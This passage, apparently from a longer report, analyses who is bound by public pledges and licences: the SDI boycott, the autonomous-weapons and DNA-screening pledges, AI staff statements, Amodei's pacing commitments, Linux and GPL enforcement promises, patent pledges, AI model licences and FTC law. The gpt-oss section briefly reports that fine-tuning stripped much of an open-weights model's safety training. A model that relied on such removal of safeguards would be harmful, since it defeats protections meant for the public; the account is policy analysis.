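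By May 1986 the organizers had about 6,500 signatures. Roughly 3,700 came from professors and other senior researchers, and the rest from graduate students and junior staff. More than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments had signed.

American professors apply for research grants in their own names, so each professor who signed could keep the promise to refuse SDI money without anyone's permission. The promise did not bind the university, which could still accept SDI money for other professors. Students were in a weaker position, because they might have to find another supervisor if theirs took the money.

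A professor who changed universities was still bound by the pledge. It is less clear whether a signer could join a defence contractor and draw a salary paid partly by SDI, because "accepting money from the programme" could include such a salary or mean only research grants. Colleagues were the most likely to notice a breach, since scientists normally name their funders when they publish.

The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. Universities sent the programme thousands of proposals, many more than it could fund, and most of its budget went to contractors and government laboratories. The political effect is harder to judge. Congress regularly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, and opponents could point out that many of the country's best physicists refused to take part. But Congress was also worried about the budget deficit, and other experts were publishing technical criticism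 of the programme.

### Companies and people on the same pledge

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. When the institute announced the pledge in July 2018, over 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The count has since passed 5,200. Organizations and individuals are listed separately but make the same promise.

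Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both signed, so the pledge would still cover each of them if he left. If only Hassabis had signed, he would have had to keep the laboratory out of weapons work while he ran it, but his successor could have accepted a weapons contract. If only the laboratory had signed, Hassabis could have resigned and joined a weapons maker.

A company's signature also covers decisions that employees don't control, such as which customers to accept. Employees can cite the company's pledge when they object to an assignment, though its signature doesn't make them signatories. An engineer at Google DeepMind whose manager assigns them to an autonomous weapon can answer that the company promised not to build one. Without a company pledge, an engineer can object only on grounds of conscience, and may lose their job.

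Neither signature binds the parent company. The institute's announcement names Google DeepMind but not Google. Google dropped its own list of forbidden uses in 2025, but that did not withdraw DeepMind's older and narrower pledge, which has no end date and no procedure for leaving. DeepMind would also find it hard to argue that its merger with Google Brain ended the pledge.

Elon Musk, who controls several companies, signed as an individual. If one of those companies built an autonomous weapon with his approval, he would have broken his promise by supporting the work, but the company would not be in breach unless it had signed too.

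The signers wrote that "we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard". This is closer to a vow than to a promise made to someone else, so nobody has a special right to complain if a signer breaks it. Nobody is responsible for checking, either. The online form for new signatures collects only a full name, so the institute has no obvious way to follow a signer from one employer to the next. DeepMind employees came closest to policing such promises with their 2024 letter about Google's military customers, though they had not shown that anyone had built an autonomous weapon.

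### Protein designers and the DNA they buy

In March 2024 a group of scientists who use AI to design new proteins published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker. They agreed to ten commitments, some of them very general, such as to "conduct research for the benefit of society".

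In the most specific commitment, the signers promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's standards for screening orders. A protein that exists only on a computer can't hurt anyone, and a laboratory normally needs synthetic DNA to make it. Screening gives suppliers a chance to catch a dangerous sequence before they manufacture it.

The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* says that the scientists who signed lead research teams. This makes the promise more useful than its small number of signers suggests. A student who orders DNA usually hasn't signed, but the head of the laboratory has and can tell the student which suppliers to use. If the head moves to another university, the promise covers the new laboratory and no longer covers the old one, unless the next head also signs.

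The signers' employers appear beside their names. Two signers work at Google DeepMind and two at Microsoft, but listing their affiliations only identifies them and does not commit their companies. Another team at Google DeepMind could order from any supplier without putting either signer there in breach.

A purchase that broke the DNA promise would leave an invoice that the university's purchasing office and the supplier could both see, though neither has a duty under the pledge to compare it with the list of signers. The signers also promised to "report concerning research practices", so a colleague who noticed an order from a careless supplier might be obliged to report it. But signatories are to carry out the commitments in ways that are "appropriate for them". This gives them room to argue about what most of the ten commitments require, but not much room with the DNA promise, because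 it includes the word "only".

The people who most need screening are unlikely to sign the scientists' pledge. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* reports that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough screening, and that testers have obtained hazardous sequences by ordering from suppliers that screen badly or not at all. The pledge can move some business to careful suppliers, but it can't force careless ones to close.

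The US government planned to do what the NIH had done in 1976 and make the promise a condition of funding. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) told researchers that from 26 October 2024 federal agencies would require funding recipients to buy only from suppliers that attested to screening. The plan depended on an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as the centre notes in *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. The rescission did not affect promises that researchers had made personally.

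Some of the scientists have since turned to legislators. In 2026, researchers and companies published an open letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, that calls on US lawmakers to make screening mandatory. Baker is among the signers on a copy of *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. If he bought unscreened DNA, he would break the promise he made in 2024 about his own conduct, but he would only look inconsistent with his 2026 request that lawmakers regulate others.

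### "Pacing the Frontier"

That distinction is essential to understanding "Pacing the Frontier", the largest statement that AI company staff have signed, which appeared on 28 July 2026. A copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and by early August Willison (2026) quoted a total of 1,324.

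The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They want to be able to slow down if necessary, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for a pause.

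The signers do not promise to do anything. An engineer could sign and spend the next day making a model train faster without breaking any commitment. Signers who change jobs also have no duty to carry to their next employer. The list only records where people worked when they signed, and it includes some who have changed employers, such as Jan Leike, who is listed under Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

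On the first day, 267 people signed without giving their names. Signing anonymously is reasonable for a request, which gains force from the number of people making it, but would make little sense for a promise, because nobody could tell whether an anonymous signer had kept it.

The signers don't agree on much beyond the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in the comment beside his signature. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Stephanie Chan of Google said she had signed "in a personal capacity". Most others didn't say this, but an engineer who lists a job title is not necessarily stating the company's opinion.

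A request can still lead to a promise. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the need for coordination, and that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms for it before the government gets involved. The signers have openly expressed a worry, but not the readiness that Gilbert's joint commitments require. The statement may also reassure a company that its competitors' staff would welcome a slowdown, although it doesn't show that the competitors themselves would agree to one.

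Staff can also direct a request at their own employers. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They urged their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure to loosen restrictions on military AI. Each company could have granted this request on its own, whereas no single company can create an international system for pacing research. But urging an employer to refuse a contract does not commit the signers to refuse to work on it.

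### When an executive writes "we"

Dario Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" as Anthropic's chief executive. His signature commits Anthropic no more than an engineer's does, since he was only asking the government to act. OpenAI made its own statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company wrote that it "hope[s] to contribute" to the government's work, which commits it to very little.

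Executives often leave it unclear whom they are speaking for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". His "we" could be OpenAI, the industry or everybody. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more careful. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote "I believe that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. This is a personal view, so OpenAI doesn't break a promise by carrying on. OpenAI did decide as a company to pause some of its training after the Hugging Face hack, but it did not promise to pause again after the next incident.

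Amodei's essay of November 2026, which he published on his personal website, contains all of these types of statement. He switches repeatedly between "I" and "we", for example using "I" when he suggests laws that Congress could pass and "we" when he reports delaying a model. The table sorts his main statements by what Anthropic would have to do to go back on them.

| Statement | Type | What would contradict it |
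|---|---|---|
| Congress should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Personal view | Nothing that Anthropic does |
| Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January | Company decision | Starting the training early |
| Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety progress is unsatisfactory | Conditional promise | Starting in January despite being dissatisfied |
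| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models | Promise, described as an experiment | Using the model for this research sooner |
| If "we" came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop" | Conditional promise or prediction | Continuing after losing that belief |

In describing the delay, Amodei was mostly reporting a decision Anthropic had already made. If the report were false, he would have misled people, not broken a promise. But he published the essay before the six weeks had passed, so "at least six weeks" also told readers what the company would do in December. If it had started on 10 December, he would have gone back on his word.

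The 14-day wait is closer to a pledge, because it applies to models that don't exist yet. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls it "Dario's commitment", but Amodei can't be the only party bound, or even the main one. Anthropic's researchers would use the model, and a chief executive has at least apparent authority to announce how they will work. If he resigned, the commitment would stay with Anthropic, unlike his views on legislation.

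Amodei's promise to wait might not last. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer, but an experiment can also end. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" its steps over time, so they were not yet formal. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a new chief executive could drop a promise made in an essay without that approval, simply by publishing another essay.

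Anthropic's promised wait of 14 days is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei personally recommends for everyone, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out. He can hold without contradiction that a law should require more than a company can reasonably do alone. But anyone who reads only his recommendation will overestimate what Anthropic has promised. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's version would delay it by about two weeks if the wait stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress. It estimates the effect of the training delay at only two or three days.

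Amodei had a legal reason to present these steps as unilateral, since subscribers were already suing Anthropic and its competitors over their leaders' calls for a slowdown. Acting alone also means no other company has a right to complain if Anthropic stops taking them.

#### Who would notice

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked how anyone could tell whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished training one set of models and be spending the time refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that the announcement was so public that someone inside the company would blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead.

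That is plausible for the training run, which involves many people and a lot of computing power. The 14-day wait would be harder to police. A researcher who asked a new model to improve some training code on the tenth day would be breaking the rule, but perhaps only a few colleagues would know. To recognize the violation, they would also have to agree that the model "advances the frontier" and that the code was for improving future models, and Anthropic decides both.

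Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and Amodei writes that the company has begun working with evaluators who have roughly an employee's access. These outsiders could notice an early use of the model if someone asks them to look for it. In September Amodei conceded the weakness of relying on a company's own reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

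### What personal pledges can achieve

A personal pledge gives signers a specific promise to hold themselves to. People who have promised not to build a weapon don't have to decide again each time a manager makes the project sound more appealing. They also risk their reputation if they break the promise, which matters in a field where researchers know one another and often change employers. The pledge still applies when they change jobs. If Inflection's engineers had signed one in 2023, it would have continued to apply to them at Microsoft.

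Staff who are hard to replace can change what their employer does by refusing to work. In 2018 a group of Google engineers reportedly delayed the company's bid for secret military work by refusing to build a security feature it needed. Amodei describes a milder form of this pressure. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in telling this story, but companies competing for a few thousand researchers would plausibly listen to them.

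The usual objection to refusing the work is that somebody else will do it. When Google gave up its drone contract in 2018, the Pentagon found other suppliers, and SDI had thousands of willing applicants. Thompson would reply that this does not excuse the person who does the work, and he is right about blame. But a pledge meant to prevent a danger has to do more than keep its signers innocent. If the most careful people leave a laboratory, the remaining staff may be less likely to object to the next model.

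The Berg letter avoided this problem because its signers included many of the leading people in a new technique and others in the field were willing to join them. AI companies employ thousands of people with the relevant skills, so a similar pledge would need many more signatures, or signatures from the people who control the computers.

Most employees also can't give the public the promise it wants, that the company won't train a dangerous model. An engineer can only promise not to train one personally. Executives have much more control over what the company does, at least while they stay in office, but the promises in Amodei's essay are Anthropic's and wouldn't restrain him at another company. A chief executive who wanted to stay bound after changing jobs could write, "I will not lead or fund the training of a model above this threshold without an outside test, whoever employs me." The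 signer's next employer would then have to decide whether to accept that promise.

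## Open-source pledges and licences

Open-source software comes with a public licence that lets anyone copy, change and pass it on. Volunteers and employees of competing companies often write it together, and many projects are not legal entities. Such a project has no registered company to treat as the party bound by a promise, so the people drafting the promise have had to work out who "we" refers to.

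### The Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement

Thousands of people and companies own the copyright in parts of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and Android phones. They license it under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone distribute the kernel as long as they offer its source code. A company that breaks this condition, even by mistake, immediately loses its licence, and each copyright holder can sue it separately.

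Patrick McHardy, a former core developer of the kernel's firewall software, Netfilter, used this power to demand money from companies in Germany. Other kernel developers responded in October 2017 with a public promise, the *Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement*, which is part of the Linux kernel documentation. More than 100 of them agree that a company gets its licence back for good if it fixes a first violation within 30 days of a complaint, or if nobody complains within 60 days after the violation ends.

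The signers make this promise "on behalf of ourselves and any successors to our copyright interests". They speak only for themselves and not for any employer, "except where noted below". Some names are followed by a company in brackets, such as "Kees Cook (Google)". The natural reading is that these signers speak for the company, if it authorized them to. In the protein designers' pledge, by contrast, an affiliation only identifies the signer.

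The brackets matter because employers usually own the code their staff write at work. An engineer who signs without them may own very little of the kernel, so their promise not to sue may cover very little code.

The statement has a named promisee, the "users of the Linux kernel", unlike the Seoul text. It is also easy to enforce, because a signer who breaks it has to make a legal claim against somebody, and that person can show a judge the promise, the complaint and the date of the repair. As the defendant, that person may be able to use promissory estoppel even in countries that allow it only as a defence.

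#### Who is the community?

Some developers objected to the wording. In the mailing-list discussion *Add a file explaining the requested Linux kernel license enforcement policy*, Nikulin (2017) complained that "we" and "our development community" are undefined until the end of the document. He worried that other developers would have to prove in court that nobody had made the promise on their behalf. In a similar case, he had sued a company for using his code, and the company produced a permission covering the whole project, which a minor contributor had fraudulently sold to it.

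Another developer, David Woodhouse, pointed out that McHardy would never sign. He also thought the signers were giving up leverage over companies that release their source code bit by bit and never quite finish. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had submitted the statement, replied that lawyers involved in McHardy's cases expected the statement to help.

McHardy accepted limits only after other developers sued him in 2020. In the netfilter project's *Translation Court Order and Settlement* (2022), the parties agree not to enforce their copyrights in the kernel or Netfilter's software without the consent of a majority of Netfilter's active core team. The netfilter project (2022) went further in its announcement, writing that "any decision-making" about Netfilter-related enforcement should follow a majority vote. But a reader of the German text noted in an online discussion, *Netfilter project* (2022),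 that the settlement legally binds only McHardy and the three developers who sued him. A Netfilter developer outside the case could still sue without asking the core team.

### Three versions of the GPL Cooperation Commitment

In November 2017 Red Hat, Facebook, Google and IBM adopted the GPL Cooperation Commitment, a similar promise to give licence violators a second chance. According to Red Hat's *GPL Initiative Grows Over 40%*, more than 60 organizations eventually joined. The commitment has separate versions for companies, individuals and projects, each of which defines the promisor differently.

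| Text | Who promises | Successors to the copyright | Provision for changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux statement | The named signers, for "ourselves" | Included | None |
| Commitment for companies | "[Company] and its subsidiaries" | Included | The company may publish a new edition |
| Commitment for individuals | "I", for software whose copyright "I personally own" | Included | None |
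| Commitment for projects | "each contributor to this repository" | Included | None |

The definition in the company version includes subsidiaries but not parent companies. The AI pledges leave open whether subsidiaries are covered. If the Seoul text had used this definition, Microsoft's promise would clearly cover its subsidiary LinkedIn.

The same version is less clear about how long the promise lasts. The company "intends this Commitment to be irrevocable," but under the next sentence it may modify the commitment by publishing a new edition. The company could argue that a new edition can remove the second chance. A user could answer that this would make "irrevocable" meaningless, so new editions can only add to the promise or change its details. The user's argument seems better, especially for someone who started distributing the software under the old edition.

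The GPL Cooperation Commitment for individuals explicitly excludes code owned by signers' employers. The list of signers doesn't show which of them hold copyright in relevant code, and those who hold none have expressed support without giving anything up. Some names also appear more than once.

The project version, SPDX's *GPL Cooperation Commitment 1.0*, defines "we" as each contributor "as of the date of inclusion of this file". The Commitment's guidance for projects explains that this means people who contribute from that date on, though the wording could easily be read as meaning those who had already contributed by then. Suppose a project adds the file in 2019. Ana, who last contributed in 2016, is not bound, but Ben, who contributes in 2020, is bound because contributors normally license their work on the project's current terms. If Ben works for a company that owns his code, the promise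 covers that company's subsidiaries too.

This is a distributive promise that binds each person who joins. An AI research consortium could do the same by requiring contributors to accept its pledge, but it could not bind members who had already left.

### When a promise follows a patent to a new owner

All these texts include terms meant to bind successors, but people can't usually impose a duty on a stranger by announcing it, so a later owner of the copyright might say that it never agreed. One answer, given in the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy Applauds Linux Community's Promotion of Principled Copyleft Enforcement* (2017), is that the Linux statement changes the licence on the signers' own code. If so, a buyer gets the code with the extra permission already attached, much as the buyer of a house may have to accept an existing tenant.

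Patent law makes a similar distinction. Law360 (2020) explains that a licence to use an invention, or a promise not to sue over its use, binds the patent's new owner. An agreement to arbitrate disputes does not, because it doesn't concern the use of the invention. Michaels (2016), in *Patent Transfer And The Bundle of Sticks*, likewise argues that a sale can't cancel existing licences but also can't make the buyer a party to every term of a complicated licence agreement. A promise to grant licences in future is harder to classify, because nobody has a licence yet.

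#### The N-Data case

In 1994, engineers at the IEEE, a body that sets technical standards, were writing a faster version of Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks. National Semiconductor wanted them to adopt its technology for connecting devices that run at different speeds. It promised that if they did, "National will offer to license" the technology to anyone for a single payment of $1,000. The engineers adopted the technology, and manufacturers built it into their products.

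In 1998 National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by its former employees, and gave Vertical a copy of the promise. In 2002 Vertical told the IEEE that new terms would "supersede" the old ones, and began demanding far more than $1,000 for a licence. In late 2003 it transferred the patents to N-Data, whose owner had been Vertical's patent lawyer and knew about the promise. N-Data rejected requests for the $1,000 licence and sued some of the companies that would not pay more.

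The FTC (2008) accused N-Data of unfair competition and unfair business practices, and N-Data settled. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2008) required N-Data to offer a company the $1,000 licence before enforcing the patents against it. If the company ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but had to make a second offer at $35,000.

National had promised in its letter only what National itself would do. The order also binds N-Data's successors and the affiliates N-Data controls. N-Data could transfer the patents only to a single buyer who agreed in writing to be bound, and had to file that agreement with the FTC 30 days in advance. Each violation of a final order could cost $11,000.

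The case does not establish that pledges generally bind later owners. N-Data admitted no violation, no court ruled on the theory, and the commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. FTC Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras dissented, objecting that National had not tricked the IEEE into choosing its technology and that the majority was using consumer protection law to protect large corporations.

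The majority also limited its argument. The FTC wrote in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008) that "merely breaching a prior commitment is not enough". The breach mattered because the promise had helped National's technology win a place in the standard, and manufacturers could no longer switch to another. A company that buys an AI developer will probably know about its safety pledges too, but it would be much harder to show that a whole industry had built its products around one of them and was now locked in.

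#### Contreras on which pledges should bind

In *Patent Pledges* (2015), the legal scholar Jorge Contreras defines a patent pledge as a voluntary commitment to the public to limit the use of one's patents, made without direct payment. He studied more than 150 pledges made outside standards bodies. Tesla made one in 2014, when Elon Musk announced that the company would not sue anyone who used its technology in good faith.

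Contreras identifies patent transfers, obscurity and impermanence as the main dangers to such pledges. He proposes a public register, which would make it hard for a buyer of the patents to claim it had never heard of the pledge. He would enforce only pledges likely to make other companies rely on them.

In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, Contreras (2015) borrows from federal securities law to propose that anyone in the relevant market could enforce a patent pledge unless they had knowingly rejected it. They would not need to have relied on the pledge, as promissory estoppel requires. The theory would also bind later buyers of the patents. This is only a proposal, and the National Academies still treat the effect of a transfer on licensing promises as a set of open questions.

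His test would favour a developer's promise to keep a downloadable AI model free to use. Other companies might build products on that model, and if a new owner started charging, they would be in the same position as the Ethernet manufacturers. A promise to test models carefully would be a weaker candidate, because few people could point to an investment they had made because of it.

### Two readings of IBM's patent pledge

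A pledge can also be unclear about who benefits from it. In 2005 IBM promised not to assert 500 of its US patents against open-source software. ADTmag's *A new salvo in the software patent wars* (2005) describes the pledge as legally binding and irrevocable, except against anyone who filed a lawsuit asserting patents or other intellectual property against open-source software.

Five years later IBM came into conflict with TurboHercules, a French company. TurboHercules sold support for Hercules, an open-source program that lets ordinary computers imitate IBM's mainframes. IBM sent the company a list of 173 patents. Two of them were among the 500, according to End Software Patents' *IBM v. TurboHercules in 2010*.

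IBM told eWEEK that it had only listed patents relevant to its mainframes and had not explicitly claimed that TurboHercules infringed them. But *Another IBM statement* (Jonathan Corbet, 2010) quotes IBM describing the pledge as "applicable to qualified open-source individuals or companies". IBM had "serious questions about whether TurboHercules qualifies", because the company belonged to organizations funded by IBM's competitors. On this reading, the pledge covers only those IBM considers qualified.

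Dan Frye, an IBM vice-president, read the pledge much more broadly in a note published by the Linux Foundation. He quoted the pledge, which covers "any Open Source Software", and wrote that IBM would not assert the 500 patents against any such software.

Frye's reading fits the text better. The passages he quotes do not contain the word "qualified", and they define open-source software by its licence, regardless of who its users' allies are. IT Review's *Why I Believe IBM is Free to Sue The Pants Off TurboHercules* distinguishes the company from the Hercules software. The distinction would matter if TurboHercules sold closed software of its own, but IBM had promised not to assert the patents against the "development, use or distribution" of open-source software, which only people and companies can do.

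Under either reading, the pledge would not have protected TurboHercules from a lawsuit, because IBM had made no promise about the other 171 patents. IBM did not sue, so no court had to choose between the two readings.

### Debian's promise and its users' licences

IBM's pledge covers what IBM won't do to outsiders, while the Debian Social Contract is a project's promise about how it will run itself. Debian is a volunteer project that publishes a free operating system. It is not a legal entity, and an American non-profit, Software in the Public Interest, holds money and trademarks for it.

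In Debian's 1997 Social Contract, "we" promise, among other things, to keep the system entirely free and not to hide problems. New members agree to follow it in their Debian work. If a member adds a proprietary program to the main system, anyone can file a public bug report, and other members can remove the program. A user has no obvious way to sue Debian for breaking the promise.

Debian's members can change the Social Contract only by a three-to-one majority vote. In 2004 they tightened its wording, realized that their next release would not comply, and voted to postpone the change. In 2022 they voted to let the official installer include proprietary firmware, which many laptops need. Debian can therefore weaken its promise, as Anthropic did, but the people bound by it have to do so openly and in large numbers.

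The Social Contract binds Debian's members, but not people who merely use Debian's work. The makers of Ubuntu, an operating system based on Debian, can offer proprietary drivers without breaking Debian's promise. But they must obey the GPL whenever they distribute a GPL program they got from Debian, because the licence comes with the program and is what gives them permission to copy it.

### How a Responsible AI Licence passes on restrictions

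Debian does not accept software into its main system if the licence forbids particular uses. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are designed to forbid particular uses. BLOOM, a language model made by a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under RAILs in 2022. Their licences prohibit uses such as exploiting children and giving medical advice.

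Suppose Northlight, the company imagined earlier, publishes a model's weights under this type of licence. Ana fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for her own purpose. She gives her version to a hosting company, which lets customers use it over the internet.

The licence treats Ana's version as a derivative of Northlight's model. She has to make the restrictions an enforceable part of her agreement with the host, tell the host about them, and provide a copy of the licence. Running a model as an online service also counts as distribution, so the host has to do the same with its customers. Through this flow-down clause, the restrictions can pass to any number of people who have never dealt with Northlight.

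If a customer uses the model for something forbidden, the host can cut off access. Ana can complain if the host left the restrictions out of its terms. Northlight can argue that anyone who breaks the restrictions has lost permission to use the model. A person harmed by the customer is probably not a party to any of these agreements and would have to rely on ordinary law.

#### Where the chain breaks

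The restrictions can disappear whenever someone redistributes the model. If Ana publishes her version without them, she breaks her agreement with Northlight, but the next user has not agreed to anything. Northlight could still sue that user for copyright infringement if it owns a copyright in the weights. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, because a computer produces the weights automatically and copyright normally requires a human author. Without a copyright, Northlight would mostly have to rely on its contract with Ana.

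A user can also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The licences for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion treat such a copy as a derivative, but Northlight would have to prove where the new model came from. With a model like BLOOM, it may also be unclear which of the many people and institutions involved should bring the case.

Meta's Llama models have a different licence with similar restrictions, including a ban on military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutions, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta called the army's use of its models unauthorized. It was clear under the licence who was in breach, and the published research was evidence of it, but Meta had no practical way to take the model back.

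The licence also doesn't restrict Northlight itself. Unless Northlight has also pledged not to, it could use the model to offer medical advice while forbidding everyone else to do so.

### What OpenAI could promise about gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, one of the original Seoul signatories, released two models whose weights anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify, sell and host the models without passing on any restrictions on use. In a short usage policy, OpenAI asks users to obey the law. It therefore has little basis for a complaint against someone who fine-tunes a model to answer dangerous questions.

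OpenAI's Seoul promise could therefore govern mainly its own decision to release the models. The promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous would mean little if OpenAI tested only the version it published, because attackers could foreseeably remove the safeguards.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even this version stayed below the "High" threshold in its safety framework. It also found that other downloadable models were already nearly as capable in biology.

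The first finding is more relevant to the pledge because it compares the model with a threshold. The second is about how much difference the release makes. It is a reasonable argument for publishing the model, but if every developer relied on it, each could justify releasing a model slightly more dangerous than the last.

Soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the researcher Jack Morris published a version he had retrained to behave more like a raw model, which undid much of its safety training. Morris did not breach the licence, and he had made no pledge. If OpenAI's tests were sound, it did not break its Seoul promise either, because it had assumed that people would retrain the model in this way. A promise that "our models will refuse" would have failed within days, unless "our models" meant only the copies OpenAI runs itself.

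The weakness of this approach is that OpenAI had to judge the model's risks correctly before releasing it. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it after discovering a new danger. If somebody finds a much better way to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for hacking, OpenAI can publish a warning and hold back its next model, but copies of gpt-oss-120b will remain on other people's computers.

Amazon and Microsoft both signed the Seoul pledge and offered OpenAI's models through their cloud services. Hosting a model for customers arguably counts as deploying it, so each company should check the risks against its own thresholds, whatever OpenAI concluded. A hosting firm that never signed has no such duty under the pledge, and the Apache licence lets it host Morris's version without asking OpenAI.

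## What courts, regulators and statutes require of the pledging party

Anyone who sues over a promise has to name the defendants, and one familiar name can stand for several legal entities. The Seoul list has only "OpenAI". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with newer laws, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible under California's AI safety law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible under the European Union's code of practice. California named two other OpenAI entities when it sued over the Hugging Face hack in November. The defendants in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit; OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls; and "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies the state may identify later.

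The law can identify the specific parties behind a loose "we" in two ways. In a deception case, a court or agency asks who made a statement, who controlled it and who took part. Under a statute such as California's, a company is bound because of what it does, such as training a very large model, whether or not it has promised anything.

### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The N-Data case rested on unfairness. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

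A broken promise is not automatically deceptive, because the company may have meant it when it made it. The FTC has a stronger case when a company makes a false claim about its current practice ("we test every model before release") or leaves a promise on its website after it has stopped keeping it.

In a 2019 decision, the FTC held Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, responsible for a false promise made to users of an app that another company ran. That company belonged to the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, who had used a Facebook personality quiz to collect data for the firm. People who took the quiz were told that "we" would not download their names or other identifying information, but the app collected their Facebook user IDs, which lead to their profiles. The FTC also found that Cambridge Analytica kept claiming to belong to Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring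 personal data from Europe, after its membership had lapsed. Kogan and the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled separately and accepted orders that bound them personally.

The decision is weak precedent because Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and did not defend itself. But Privacy Shield resembled an AI pledge in that joining was voluntary, and a company that joined made public claims the FTC could test.

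Section 5 can also bind people and companies that made no promise themselves. The FTC can act against executives who took part in a deception or had the authority to control it, and against affiliates that operate as a single business. The FTC generally has no power over charities, so OpenAI's Charter was probably outside Section 5 in 2018, when OpenAI was only a nonprofit. Consumers can't sue under Section 5. For a first offence the FTC usually orders a company to stop, and it can seek fines if the company disobeys.

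In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays an ABC News report that the investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts. The following month the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC did not say publicly which of the companies' statements, if any, it doubted.

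### Puffery

Shareholders who lose money when a company turns out to be less careful than it claimed can sue under securities law. They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important to investors. Courts often dismiss these suits because the statement was puffery, a claim too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

Hewlett-Packard won such a case in 2017. In 2006, its investigators obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. After the scandal, the company promoted a revised code of conduct that included the sentence "we make ethical decisions". Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken the code, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports, and the share price fell. A pension fund sued the company and Hurd on behalf of shareholders, and the federal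 appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal. It held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", and that treating such sentences as factual claims could turn any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

Hewlett-Packard was plainly the company behind the "we", and its chief executive had broken the code, but the shareholders still lost because the sentence was too general. Many sentences in AI pledges are also too general. A commitment to "empower" a trust and safety team would probably count as puffery, but a company's statement that it tested a model before release is a factual claim that a court could find false.

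### California's SB 53

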